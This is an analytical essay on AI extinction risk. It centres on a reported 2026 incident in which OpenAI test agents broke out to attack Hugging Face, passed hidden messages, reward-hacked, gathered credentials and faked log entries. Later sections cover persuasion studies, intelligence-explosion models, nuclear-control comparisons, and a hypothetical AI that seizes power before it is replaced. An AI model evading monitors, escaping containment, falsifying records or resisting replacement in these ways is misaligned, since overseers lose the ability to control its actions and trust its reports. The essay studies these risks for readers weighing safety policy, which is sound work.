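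OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It then locked away the research model, delayed training other advanced models, and began to isolate its test environments more strictly and monitor its models' reasoning more closely. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot", and one of METR's investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last one people get.

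These systems were not superintelligent, and nobody found any sign that they aimed to harm humanity. But METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which makes the lack of evidence less reassuring. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR states that, except where noted, the cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions.

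### Did the agents defeat layered defences?

OpenAI had chances to stop the agents sooner but missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents began leaving messages for one another in May, during training, and an OpenAI team saw some of this late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The server crashed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages.

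After people closed one route, the agents found another, which a flood would not have done. This ability to find new routes makes an intelligent opponent hard to defend against. Their training may have helped somewhat, because the research model had trained while the first message board existed and might have learned to look for one.

But the company's defences were not independent. A single server supplied software to agents that were supposed to be separate, and was also connected to the internet. The agents misused it to get round both the barrier between them and the barrier to the outside world. OpenAI's technical report concludes that security controls must be independent of one another. Independence is also required for multiplying three chances of one in ten to get one in a thousand.

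OpenAI had turned off other defences. The company claims the safeguards on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. METR did not test this, but thinks one set of these safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Hugging Face had its own defences and cut the agents off on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack.

The incident is good evidence that capable agents can find gaps in weak or connected defences, but much weaker evidence about whether they could beat strong defences that share nothing an attacker could exploit.

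### Unintended goals

RAND concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI system would have to aim for it, control key physical systems, persuade people and hide its actions, and be able to keep operating without people. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is much stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

No AI system is known to have adopted the objective of killing everyone, but developers keep producing systems that pursue objectives nobody intended. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

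OpenAI blames its own incident partly on reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to earn the reward that developers use in training. In one case, a system had to recreate a software package. It briefly considered in its reasoning whether copying the original was allowed, then obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. Complicated cheating like this became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the rewards reinforced it.

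Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting passwords, access and information that might help the group. Others risked failing their tasks to run experiments for the rest. This looks like the pursuit of instrumental goals that Omohundro predicted in 2008. A simpler explanation may be that OpenAI had trained its models to work together in other settings, and they kept doing so where they were not supposed to.

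The agents were only trying to pass a test, which is very far from trying to kill anyone. But a person could give an AI system the objective of killing people, so the system would not need to form it by itself. Russell says in Prothom Alo's explainer that he thinks the risk from human misuse is higher "in the next year or two". A terrorist with a few hundred obedient agents would satisfy RAND's first condition without any misalignment.

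### Access to computers and physical systems

Models from companies other than OpenAI can also break into computers. METR notes that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. It also cites an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, on unsanctioned behaviour during the institute's own cyber tests. Rendall and colleagues list an incident at the institute as one of the cases where AI systems knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward.

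RAND's condition, though, is about missile launchers and chemical plants. Access to a company's servers is useful against these only if they are connected to a network or somebody acts on what the computers show. The agents controlled no machinery in July. Their success is a reason to keep dangerous equipment off shared networks, as Sotos and Fearon both suggest for different reasons, but it doesn't show that an AI system could launch a missile.

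### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system for about 15 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

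The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had three weeks' notice, paid research time and cash prizes. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the debaters moved people's opinions by about 8 points and AI moved them by about 13. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

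AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

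Five to ten months later, AI's influence on opinions had fallen from about 13 points to 2, and its effect on donations had disappeared within five months. The participants had also volunteered for paid surveys, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that, outside an experiment, a system might be unable to reach the people it was meant to persuade.

The study is weak evidence that AI could persuade anyone to help with mass murder, because giving away part of a £1 bonus costs very little. But a hostile system could hide its purpose and ask many people for small favours that looked harmless. Even if the persuasion wore off in a few months, it might last long enough for each favour.

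### Recognising tests and hiding

According to Rendall and colleagues, the newest AI systems recognise many tests and sometimes behave differently during them. Their sources include OpenAI's documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack knew that they were taking a test and thought a great deal about how OpenAI would score it, but this didn't help them much because they misunderstood the scoring. At least 20 percent of the agents METR studied also showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of what they had done, and about 7 percent of the records contained faked entries.

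METR found that the fakes were all small trials and easy to spot, though it could have missed better ones. In the cases it saw, the agents tried to fool the scoring program rather than people. They made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, so investigators could read their plans. A system hiding from people would presumably try to disguise its reasoning too.

The investigation had a related weakness. There was far too much material for three people to read, so METR used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the agents lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. Companies that use AI to monitor AI face the same difficulty. If the monitor shares a fault with the system it watches, it adds less protection than an independent monitor would.

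### Operating without people

Nothing in the incident suggests that AI systems could keep operating without people. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers. A large share of them stopped at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and the attack slowed greatly. The agents later gained control of part of OpenAI's research network, but OpenAI still had the hardware and was able to deactivate the research model.

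A system that copied itself to computers elsewhere would be harder to switch off, but it would still depend on people for power, chips and repairs. No existing AI system could provide all of these itself, and there is much less evidence of progress towards that than in hacking or persuasion.

An AI system could therefore be good enough at hacking and persuasion to start a catastrophe but still be unable to kill the survivors. Such a catastrophe could still kill most people, but this gap in ability is the strongest reason to think that present systems could not get through the last layer of defence.

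### What evidence would strengthen or weaken the claim

Researchers could partly test the claim that intelligence defeats layered defence. They could protect a simulated network with three safeguards that share no hardware, software or staff, and adjust each safeguard until random faults defeat it one time in ten. They could then run thousands of trials in which agents of different ability try to get past all three.

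Random faults should defeat all three safeguards about once in 1,000 trials. The claim would be stronger if the agents defeated all three much more often, if getting past one safeguard made them better at getting past the next, and if both effects grew with the agents' ability. It would be weaker if even the most capable agents usually failed at the second or third safeguard. Such failures would be less reassuring if the agents knew they were being tested, since they might hold back.

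The claim would also gain support if a system hid its plans from the people running it, persuaded strangers to do something costly and dangerous, or kept a data centre running for a year without human help. It would be weakened if much more capable models kept failing to get past independent safeguards that were fully switched on.

Nobody can run such a trial on the world's remote communities. The evidence about them must come instead from studies of how long they could survive on their own, and from how far companies automate the mines, power stations and chip factories that a machine would need to keep looking for them.

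## Would superintelligence leave less time to respond?

A hostile machine that had to wait for companies to automate their mines and chip factories might wait for years, but many people who fear superintelligence expect it to leave almost no time to respond. They may be thinking of how fast it would think, how fast its abilities would grow, or how fast any harm it did would spread. These three kinds of speed are easy to confuse.

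A program runs faster on a faster chip without becoming any cleverer. A human mind copied into a computer and run a million times faster than a brain would get through a year of thought in about half a minute, but it would make the same kinds of mistakes as before. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) therefore treats an explosion of speed separately from an explosion of intelligence. Thinking faster is a great advantage in a hacking attack, where a slow opponent can hardly respond, but it helps much less in work that requires waiting for cells to grow.

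### How fast the harm would spread

A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in ten or fifteen minutes. The famine after a nuclear war would take much longer to develop, up to two years in the simulations by Xia's team.

An epidemic falls in between. If ten people catch a new disease and each infected person infects three others five days later, a billion people will have caught it in about 12 weeks unless something slows it down. Self-replicating machines might take from a day to many years, depending on how quickly they copied themselves and how much heat they gave off.

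Some computer programs have spread faster than any disease could. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a 376-byte program with no intelligence, infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes.

Superintelligence is therefore not clearly the fastest of these threats. It would need some means of killing people, and a missile would fly no faster if a superintelligence launched it. A superintelligence could speed up an epidemic by infecting 10,000 people at the start instead of ten, but by the same arithmetic this would save only about a month, and a well-organised group of people could do it too.

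The time to respond to a threat starts when people notice it and ends when they can no longer do anything about it. Satellites detect a missile launch almost immediately, so governments get most of the missile's half-hour flight as warning. A hostile machine might prepare in secret for months and leave people only a few days after discovering the plan before the attack began. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to connect it with its own agents, and those agents made little effort to hide their plans. The argument that superintelligence would leave less time depends mainly on secrecy and on how fast its abilities would grow.

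### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for rapid growth in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good assumed the process could repeat, with each AI system building the next.

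Even if machines can design better machines, an intelligence explosion is not certain, because the second machine might be much better than the first and the third only slightly better than the second. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues stress in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that there may be no explosion if ideas become harder to find, or if a shortage of something other than intelligence holds up the work.

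If Good was right, people would have less time to prepare. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that self-improvement would speed up AI more than it sped up safety research or public understanding. Each new system might also be so much more capable than the last that nobody could learn from the mistakes of moderately dangerous ones, and a single misaligned system could corrupt all its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. Rendall and colleagues note that states and societies might be able to adapt if superintelligence developed slowly.

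### When each doubling is shorter than the last

Much of the debate uses a simple equation:

dI/dt = c I^r

Here, I is a system's intelligence, dI/dt is its growth rate, and c is a constant. The exponent r measures how strongly the system's present intelligence speeds up further growth. Each doubling of intelligence therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes 12 months.

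| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a factor of about 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | twice as long | 1,023 years |
| 0.5 | about 1.4 times as long | 75 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.5 | about 0.7 times as long | 40 months |
| 2 | half as long | just under 24 months |

When r is below 1, growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is 2, the doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5. They all fit within 24 months because each one takes half of the time that is left. The tenth would finish about 17 hours before the end, and at 24 months the equation gives infinite intelligence.

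Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would really happen. They expect the equation to stop being accurate at some point, and the question is how much growth would come first. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls a famous 1960 model in which the world's population grew this way and reached infinity in 2026; the actual population is now about 8.2 billion.

To argue for a high value of r, Bostrom divides the effort that goes into improving a system by the difficulty of improving it. If an AI system does its own design work, and doubling its intelligence doubles the effort, r is 1. If the system also becomes easier to improve in proportion to its intelligence, r is 2. In Bostrom's example, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months.

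Bostrom supported the claim that improvement gets easier by citing Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposed that roughly constant effort had produced these gains. But Thorstad cites economic research which found that the effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. This is a serious problem for the argument, because the history Bostrom relied on suggests that improvement got harder.

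### Fermi's reactor

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk compares self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started on a squash court in Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits each one causes. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

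Fermi had his team pull out the reactor's last control rod in stages. At first, the neutron count rose and levelled off each time. Then they pulled the rod out another foot, so that each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more, and the count kept rising, doubling every two minutes. Yudkowsky thinks there could be a similarly large difference between an AI whose improvements each lead to an average of 0.9994 further improvements and one whose improvements each lead to 1.0006. He also warns against assuming that AI will improve itself slowly because researchers have made slow progress towards it. Physicists took years to build the reactor, but that was no guide to the speed of the reaction inside it.

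The reaction grew slowly because, luckily, a few neutrons appear several seconds late. Most neutrons cause another splitting within about a ten-thousandth of a second, but the late ones raise the average time between generations of splittings to about a tenth of a second. At a k of 1.0006, the reaction doubles in about 1,150 generations, or two minutes. If it could have kept itself going without the late neutrons, the same k would have doubled it every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to push a rod back in.

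Ord uses the same term, generation time, for how long AI takes to complete one cycle of improving AI. Yudkowsky's comparison is most useful here because it shows that two processes with equally strong feedback can leave very different amounts of time to respond.

The comparison is less convincing about the threshold. Before the reaction could sustain itself, a few stray neutrons kept starting short chains of splittings. A pile multiplies this supply of neutrons by ten when k is 0.9 and by a hundred when k is 0.99. Human researchers play a part in AI similar to that of the stray neutrons, since they keep adding improvements whether or not the process could continue without them. AI might therefore speed up their work greatly before it reached any threshold, and people might get more warning than the phrase "chain reaction" suggests.

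A constant k above 1 gives only exponential growth, in which each doubling takes the same time. For the doublings to get shorter, k would have to rise or the generation time would have to fall. In AI, k might fall instead as researchers used up the easiest improvements. Fermi had also measured his pile as it grew, so he could predict which layer of bricks would take k past 1, but nobody can make such a precise prediction about AI.

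### Thorstad and Ord

Thorstad doubts that r could stay above 1 while AI became hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He calls this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence.

One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs for each billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. He argues that artificial researchers would have the same trouble, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

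That is probably right, but AI could also supply many more researchers. In a model that Ord takes from economics, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1 because they get in one another's way. A second number, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, and making it twice as efficient gives twice as many researchers on the same chips, then

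r = 1 + λ − β

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2 and growth accelerates. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, r is 0.8 and growth slows. An explosion can therefore happen even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to make up for it. Ord adds that the model strictly describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and that this labour would not necessarily be any more intelligent.

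Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. Any steps that AI could not speed up would still delay AI research, as they would the drone factory. Ord reaches a similar conclusion because AI improves in rounds, in which people or machines design a system, train it and use it to build the next, whereas the growth equation treats improvement as continuous. A finite number of rounds can add only a finite amount of intelligence, so intelligence could grow towards infinity in a finite time only if the length of the rounds shrank towards zero fast enough. Ord thinks this highly unlikely.

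How long each round of improvement takes depends on what AI is improving. Ord estimates that it could take seconds to rewrite the software around a model, months to improve the main stage of training, and decades to develop a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* also predicts the shortest delays for software and the longest for chip production, because new chips can require new factories.

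Even if each round had a minimum length, people might not have much time to respond. Suppose that the doublings take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months as before, each in a single round, but that no round can take less than a month. Ten doublings would then take 28.5 months instead of just under 24. Thorstad would be right that the process had met a bottleneck, but intelligence would still be doubling every month.

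Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. Ord shows that such comparisons can mislead because they depend on the scale used. A chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of a player's strength, so the same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on the other. This weakens Thorstad's argument, but it also weakens any claim that AI is improving exponentially.

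According to *Toby Ord on where AI timelines go wrong*, a summary of a July 2026 interview, Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, although he finds one credible. Thorstad thinks slower growth would give people time to react and rival developers time to catch up, which makes it harder to argue that one system would take over. But Ord points out that even if AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring ten years of progress. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's technological progress in a decade is likely if AI companies keep scaling up their systems.

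Thorstad has a good case against the "fast" takeoff that Bostrom describes, in which superintelligence emerges within minutes, hours or days. He has a much weaker case against a tenfold acceleration that lasts a few years, which might still be too fast for governments that take several years to pass a law.

### What the measurements show

METR's time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, is the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A later correction reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

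Progress has clearly sped up, but these figures don't show why. Companies have spent more on chips and hired more researchers, so the time horizon could have grown faster without AI contributing much to its own improvement. METR also considers its current tasks too short to reliably measure time horizons beyond 16 hours.

Even a perfect version of the test might be a poor guide to an intelligence explosion. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. A system that stopped making mistakes on these tasks would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas.

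In one of its system cards, Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. This is some evidence that no intelligence explosion had begun, but the company was assessing itself, and AI could be increasingly contributing to its own improvement well before the pace doubled.

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the strength of the feedback directly. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and ask how much each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

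return on research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the return on research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They take the effect of algorithms on capability to be about 6.5. One more point on the index would therefore have to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. The loop would then have about 60 percent of the strength it needs, and they think it is getting stronger.

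This is the most useful estimate so far, but the gap between 9 and 15 percent depends on uncertain growth rates. Another cited estimate is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If so, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent and the loop is already strong enough. If research effort is growing much faster than that, the threshold rises. It may well be growing that fast, since OpenAI says the share of its research computing devoted to coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months.

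The 9 percent figure is also uncertain. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's figure for one of its models was about four times. People often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and an engineer who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments.

Any acceleration might also be brief or narrow. Suppose training a system involves two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. AI might become much better at AI research without improving nearly as much at biology or persuasion, in which case it would not be a superintelligence. In a note for METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's team call their calibration "very loose" but say they cannot rule out an extended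 and rapid acceleration.

### Plans that need things nobody has made

A superintelligence might have to wait for things that its plan needs but nobody has made yet. Sotos calls this wait a "vulnerability window", in which people could still defeat the plan. The wait could be long if the plan needed the DNA sequence of every human, or radio transmitters every thousand feet across the world. Covering just the land would take about 1.6 billion transmitters.

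This is a good reason to doubt that a mind that outgrew people overnight would also defeat them overnight. But the delay helps only if people notice what is happening and can stop it. If construction takes 18 months and people discover the plan after 17, they have one month left to respond.

A machine would also have a reason to choose plans that require little construction. It might not need the billions of doses of a virus that Sotos mentions, because far fewer could start an epidemic. Nuclear missiles already exist, so a machine could trick a government into launching them without building anything. The time to respond would also shrink as companies built automated factories and laboratories that a machine could take over, although adoption may be slow.

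A fast intelligence explosion would therefore mainly take away the time before the machine became dangerous, when people could still study weaker systems, guard laboratories and weapons, and decide whether to go on. It would still leave some time to respond afterwards, and how much would depend on what the machine needed and how well it could hide.

### What would settle the dispute

The most direct test would be to keep the numbers of researchers and chips fixed and see whether each generation of AI still produced the next one faster. Companies are unlikely to stop buying chips for an experiment, but they could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of staff and computing power and compare the teams' progress. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

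They want companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Ord suggests that regulators could require companies to report their generation times. These figures would show whether the rounds were getting shorter, which the time horizon can't.

Ord warns that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out growth towards infinity, because the feedback could weaken or strengthen later. In his example, an AI system's monthly growth rises from 10 percent to 20 and then 30. If that pattern continued, the system would never reach infinity, even though it looks as if it is heading there.

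People trying to respond in time, however, need to know about the next few doublings, and they could learn a good deal about those from measurements. If several rounds of improvement in a row each took less time than the one before, with the same staff and chips, and the new systems also improved at tasks outside AI research, that would be strong evidence that the time to respond was shrinking. If progress slowed whenever the supply of chips stopped growing, Thorstad would probably be right about the bottlenecks.

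## Is superintelligence harder to control than nuclear weapons?

Extra time to respond helps only if people have some way of stopping the danger. Coxon said that people know how to control nuclear weapons but not AI, and he had eighty years of evidence for the first part. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it now. Governments deserve some credit for this, but the physics of uranium made their job easier, and they were lucky at least twice.

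### What has kept nuclear weapons in check

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and fairly easy to measure. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need uranium with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while uranium bombs usually need about 90 percent. To enrich uranium that far, a state needs halls full of centrifuges, which foreign spies and satellites have a good chance of spotting.

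The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates that 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, could be enough for a bomb. Its inspectors visit civil nuclear sites and can weigh a country's stock. They can also test dust from a plant's walls for signs that the plant has enriched uranium further than its owners admit.

Inspectors can count finished weapons too. Under the New START treaty, Russia and the United States each agreed to deploy no more than 1,550 long-range warheads, and each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. An inspector could pick a missile and count the warheads on it.

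Other controls apply to the people who hold the weapons. Many American warheads have coded locks, called permissive action links, so that nobody can arm them without a code from higher command. Deterrence gives leaders a reason not to launch, as long as they want themselves or their country to survive.

All these controls have gaps. Iraq hid much of its enrichment work from inspectors before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the treaty that forbade it to build bombs and later tested a nuclear weapon. After Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, the IAEA could no longer verify the location of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

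### Two near misses

On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out, each about 250 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One came down by parachute and went through most of the steps that lead to an explosion, as if the crew had released it over a target. Parker Jones, a weapon safety supervisor at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

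On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system, so he reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But they would have had to decide very quickly, at one of the tensest moments of the Cold War.

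Coxon therefore overestimated human control of nuclear weapons. The United States built a safety device that worked at Goldsboro, but it had expected several others to work too. Such devices could not have helped in 1983, when the danger was that leaders would deliberately fire their weapons because of a mistake.

### Chips in place of uranium

Advanced computer chips are the closest equivalent in AI to uranium. Training the most capable systems takes many thousands of them, and Rendall and colleagues note that Taiwan supplies a large share of the world's total. Governments can count these chips, and the data centres that hold the most of them use as much electricity as a city and are visible in satellite images. Inspectors could therefore, in principle, check these data centres much as they check centrifuges.

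A finished AI system is a file. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, points out that fission needs rare materials and complex plants, whereas AI models spread cheaply once released. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection could copy a system of a trillion one-byte numbers in a little over two hours, and the owner might not notice, because the original would still be there. The thief would need chips to run it, so controlling chips would limit how many copies could run at once, but not who had a copy.

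The number of chips needed to train a given AI system also keeps falling. Cunningham and his colleagues roughly estimate that AI algorithms become about three times as efficient every year. If that continued, a system that took 100,000 chips to train this year would take about 1,200 in four years and only two in ten years. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall at anything like this rate. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. The gains may run out before then, and a superintelligence may need far more than 100,000 chips to begin with. Even so, a treaty that limited chips would have to keep lowering its limit as algorithms improved.

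Chips also have many harmless uses, and people in one country can rent the use of chips in another over the internet, which they can't do with enriched uranium. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China on 16 November 2026. The new rules cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. The most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get with a licence is Nvidia's H200, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, says they have ordered few of them.

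These rules are decent evidence that a government can restrict the supply of chips. But their main purpose is to keep the United States ahead of China, so they don't limit what American companies build.

### A product that makes money

Governments paid for nuclear weapons and had no customers, while AI companies earn more as their systems become more capable. This may be the largest practical difference between nuclear weapons and AI.

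Yudkowsky and Soares compare the development of superintelligence to an imagined nuclear industry in *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their scenario, nuclear power stations become more profitable the more their owners enrich the uranium, but at some unknown level of enrichment a station would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Half a dozen companies are enriching uranium as fast as they can, and each says it would rather take part than watch.

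Uranium is much easier to manage than AI. Most power stations gain little from fuel enriched above 5 percent, so their owners have no commercial reason to approach the roughly 90 percent typically used in weapons. Physicists also know roughly where the danger starts, and governments classify uranium as highly enriched from 20 percent. Nobody knows of a level of AI ability beyond which customers would stop paying for more, or at what level a system could overpower people.

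The comparison describes the incentives well, but it assumes that there is a threshold and that crossing it kills everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor would deny both. Profit can also encourage control, since few customers want an agent that breaks into other companies' computers. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources towards safety after one of its unreleased models escaped. But customers can only punish faults they can see, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a system that would behave well only until it no longer had to.

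Competition makes it harder for AI companies to be cautious. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks. According to NDTV, the company said less careful rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone. That may be correct, but every AI company can use the same argument to justify continuing.

Rendall and colleagues connect this to the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the least cautious member of a group to decide the outcome for everyone. If six companies each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system was safe, the chance that at least one would build it would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed to build AGI, and some of their leaders dismissed safety concerns. The price of computing power matters partly because most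 of those projects could not afford the chips to compete today.

### Guarding something that may look for a way out

An inspector who counts a country's missiles knows roughly what they can do. Rendall and colleagues stress that AI is hard to count and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. If two governments agreed not to build AI above a certain level of ability, they would need a test that both trusted, but the newest systems sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. Computing power is easier to check, but changes in algorithms keep altering what a given amount of it can produce.

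Poor measurement could also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments might disagree about how AI had changed the balance of power, and so both enter a confrontation expecting to win.

The locks on a nuclear warhead have to keep out spies and terrorists, while the controls on an AI system have to work against the system itself. AI agents look for gaps in their restrictions, as OpenAI found when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. A much more capable system might find gaps its developers did not know about, or persuade an employee to create one.

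The same skill can also help the people who build the systems that contain AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a compression program that much of the web relies on, and OpenAI repaired its defences before resuming training.

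Using AI agents to look for flaws in safeguards is better than waiting for an attack, if the agents report everything they find. METR and Redwood Research had also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its product safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A company that relies on AI to inspect its safeguards therefore still needs people or independent systems to check the AI's work.

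### The argument that there would be no second try

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would be harder to control than anything engineers have managed before, because people could not learn from the first serious failure. Researchers can safely test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity. At some point they must rely on those methods to control a system that could. That system will have options the weaker ones lacked, so the earlier tests cannot show what it will do with them. If the methods fail, the people who would have corrected the mistake will be dead or powerless.

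They compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but conditions in space may expose a fault that the tests missed, and the engineers cannot bring the probe back to fix it. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one team's software used pounds and another's used metric units. NASA could find the mistake and launch other spacecraft, but humanity could not correct its mistake and try again after losing a war with a superintelligence.

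Nuclear engineers made many mistakes and survived to correct them. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo had the force of 15 million tonnes of TNT instead of the expected 6 million or so, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would contribute almost nothing. Fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died.

In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. An indicator light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed, and part of the reactor's core melted. The American nuclear power industry then changed its control rooms and operator training. After Goldsboro and other bomber accidents, weapons engineers gradually redesigned the safety systems inside American bombs.

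People who expect AI to improve gradually reply that weaker systems will provide similar warnings. Each generation might be only a little more capable than the last, so developers would see small acts of deception or disobedience well before a system could win a war. The incidents of 2026 support this reply, because AI agents broke out of tests, investigators read their reasoning, and companies changed their defences without anyone dying.

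How likely harmless early systems are to reveal a serious fault depends on what makes the fault appear. If developers build five generations of harmless systems before the first dangerous one, and the fault has an independent 50% chance of appearing in each, the chance of no warning is only 1 in 32. But if the fault is a tendency to resist control only when resistance would succeed, it won't appear in any of the five, because they are too weak to succeed.

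However, a system may not be able to wait that long. If it expects its developers to replace it within months, it might try to take power too early, when it is likely to fail. A failed attempt would clearly warn people of the danger and give them a second chance. The claim that the first failure of control ends everything therefore holds only for a system that is already strong enough to succeed, or that judges its own strength correctly.

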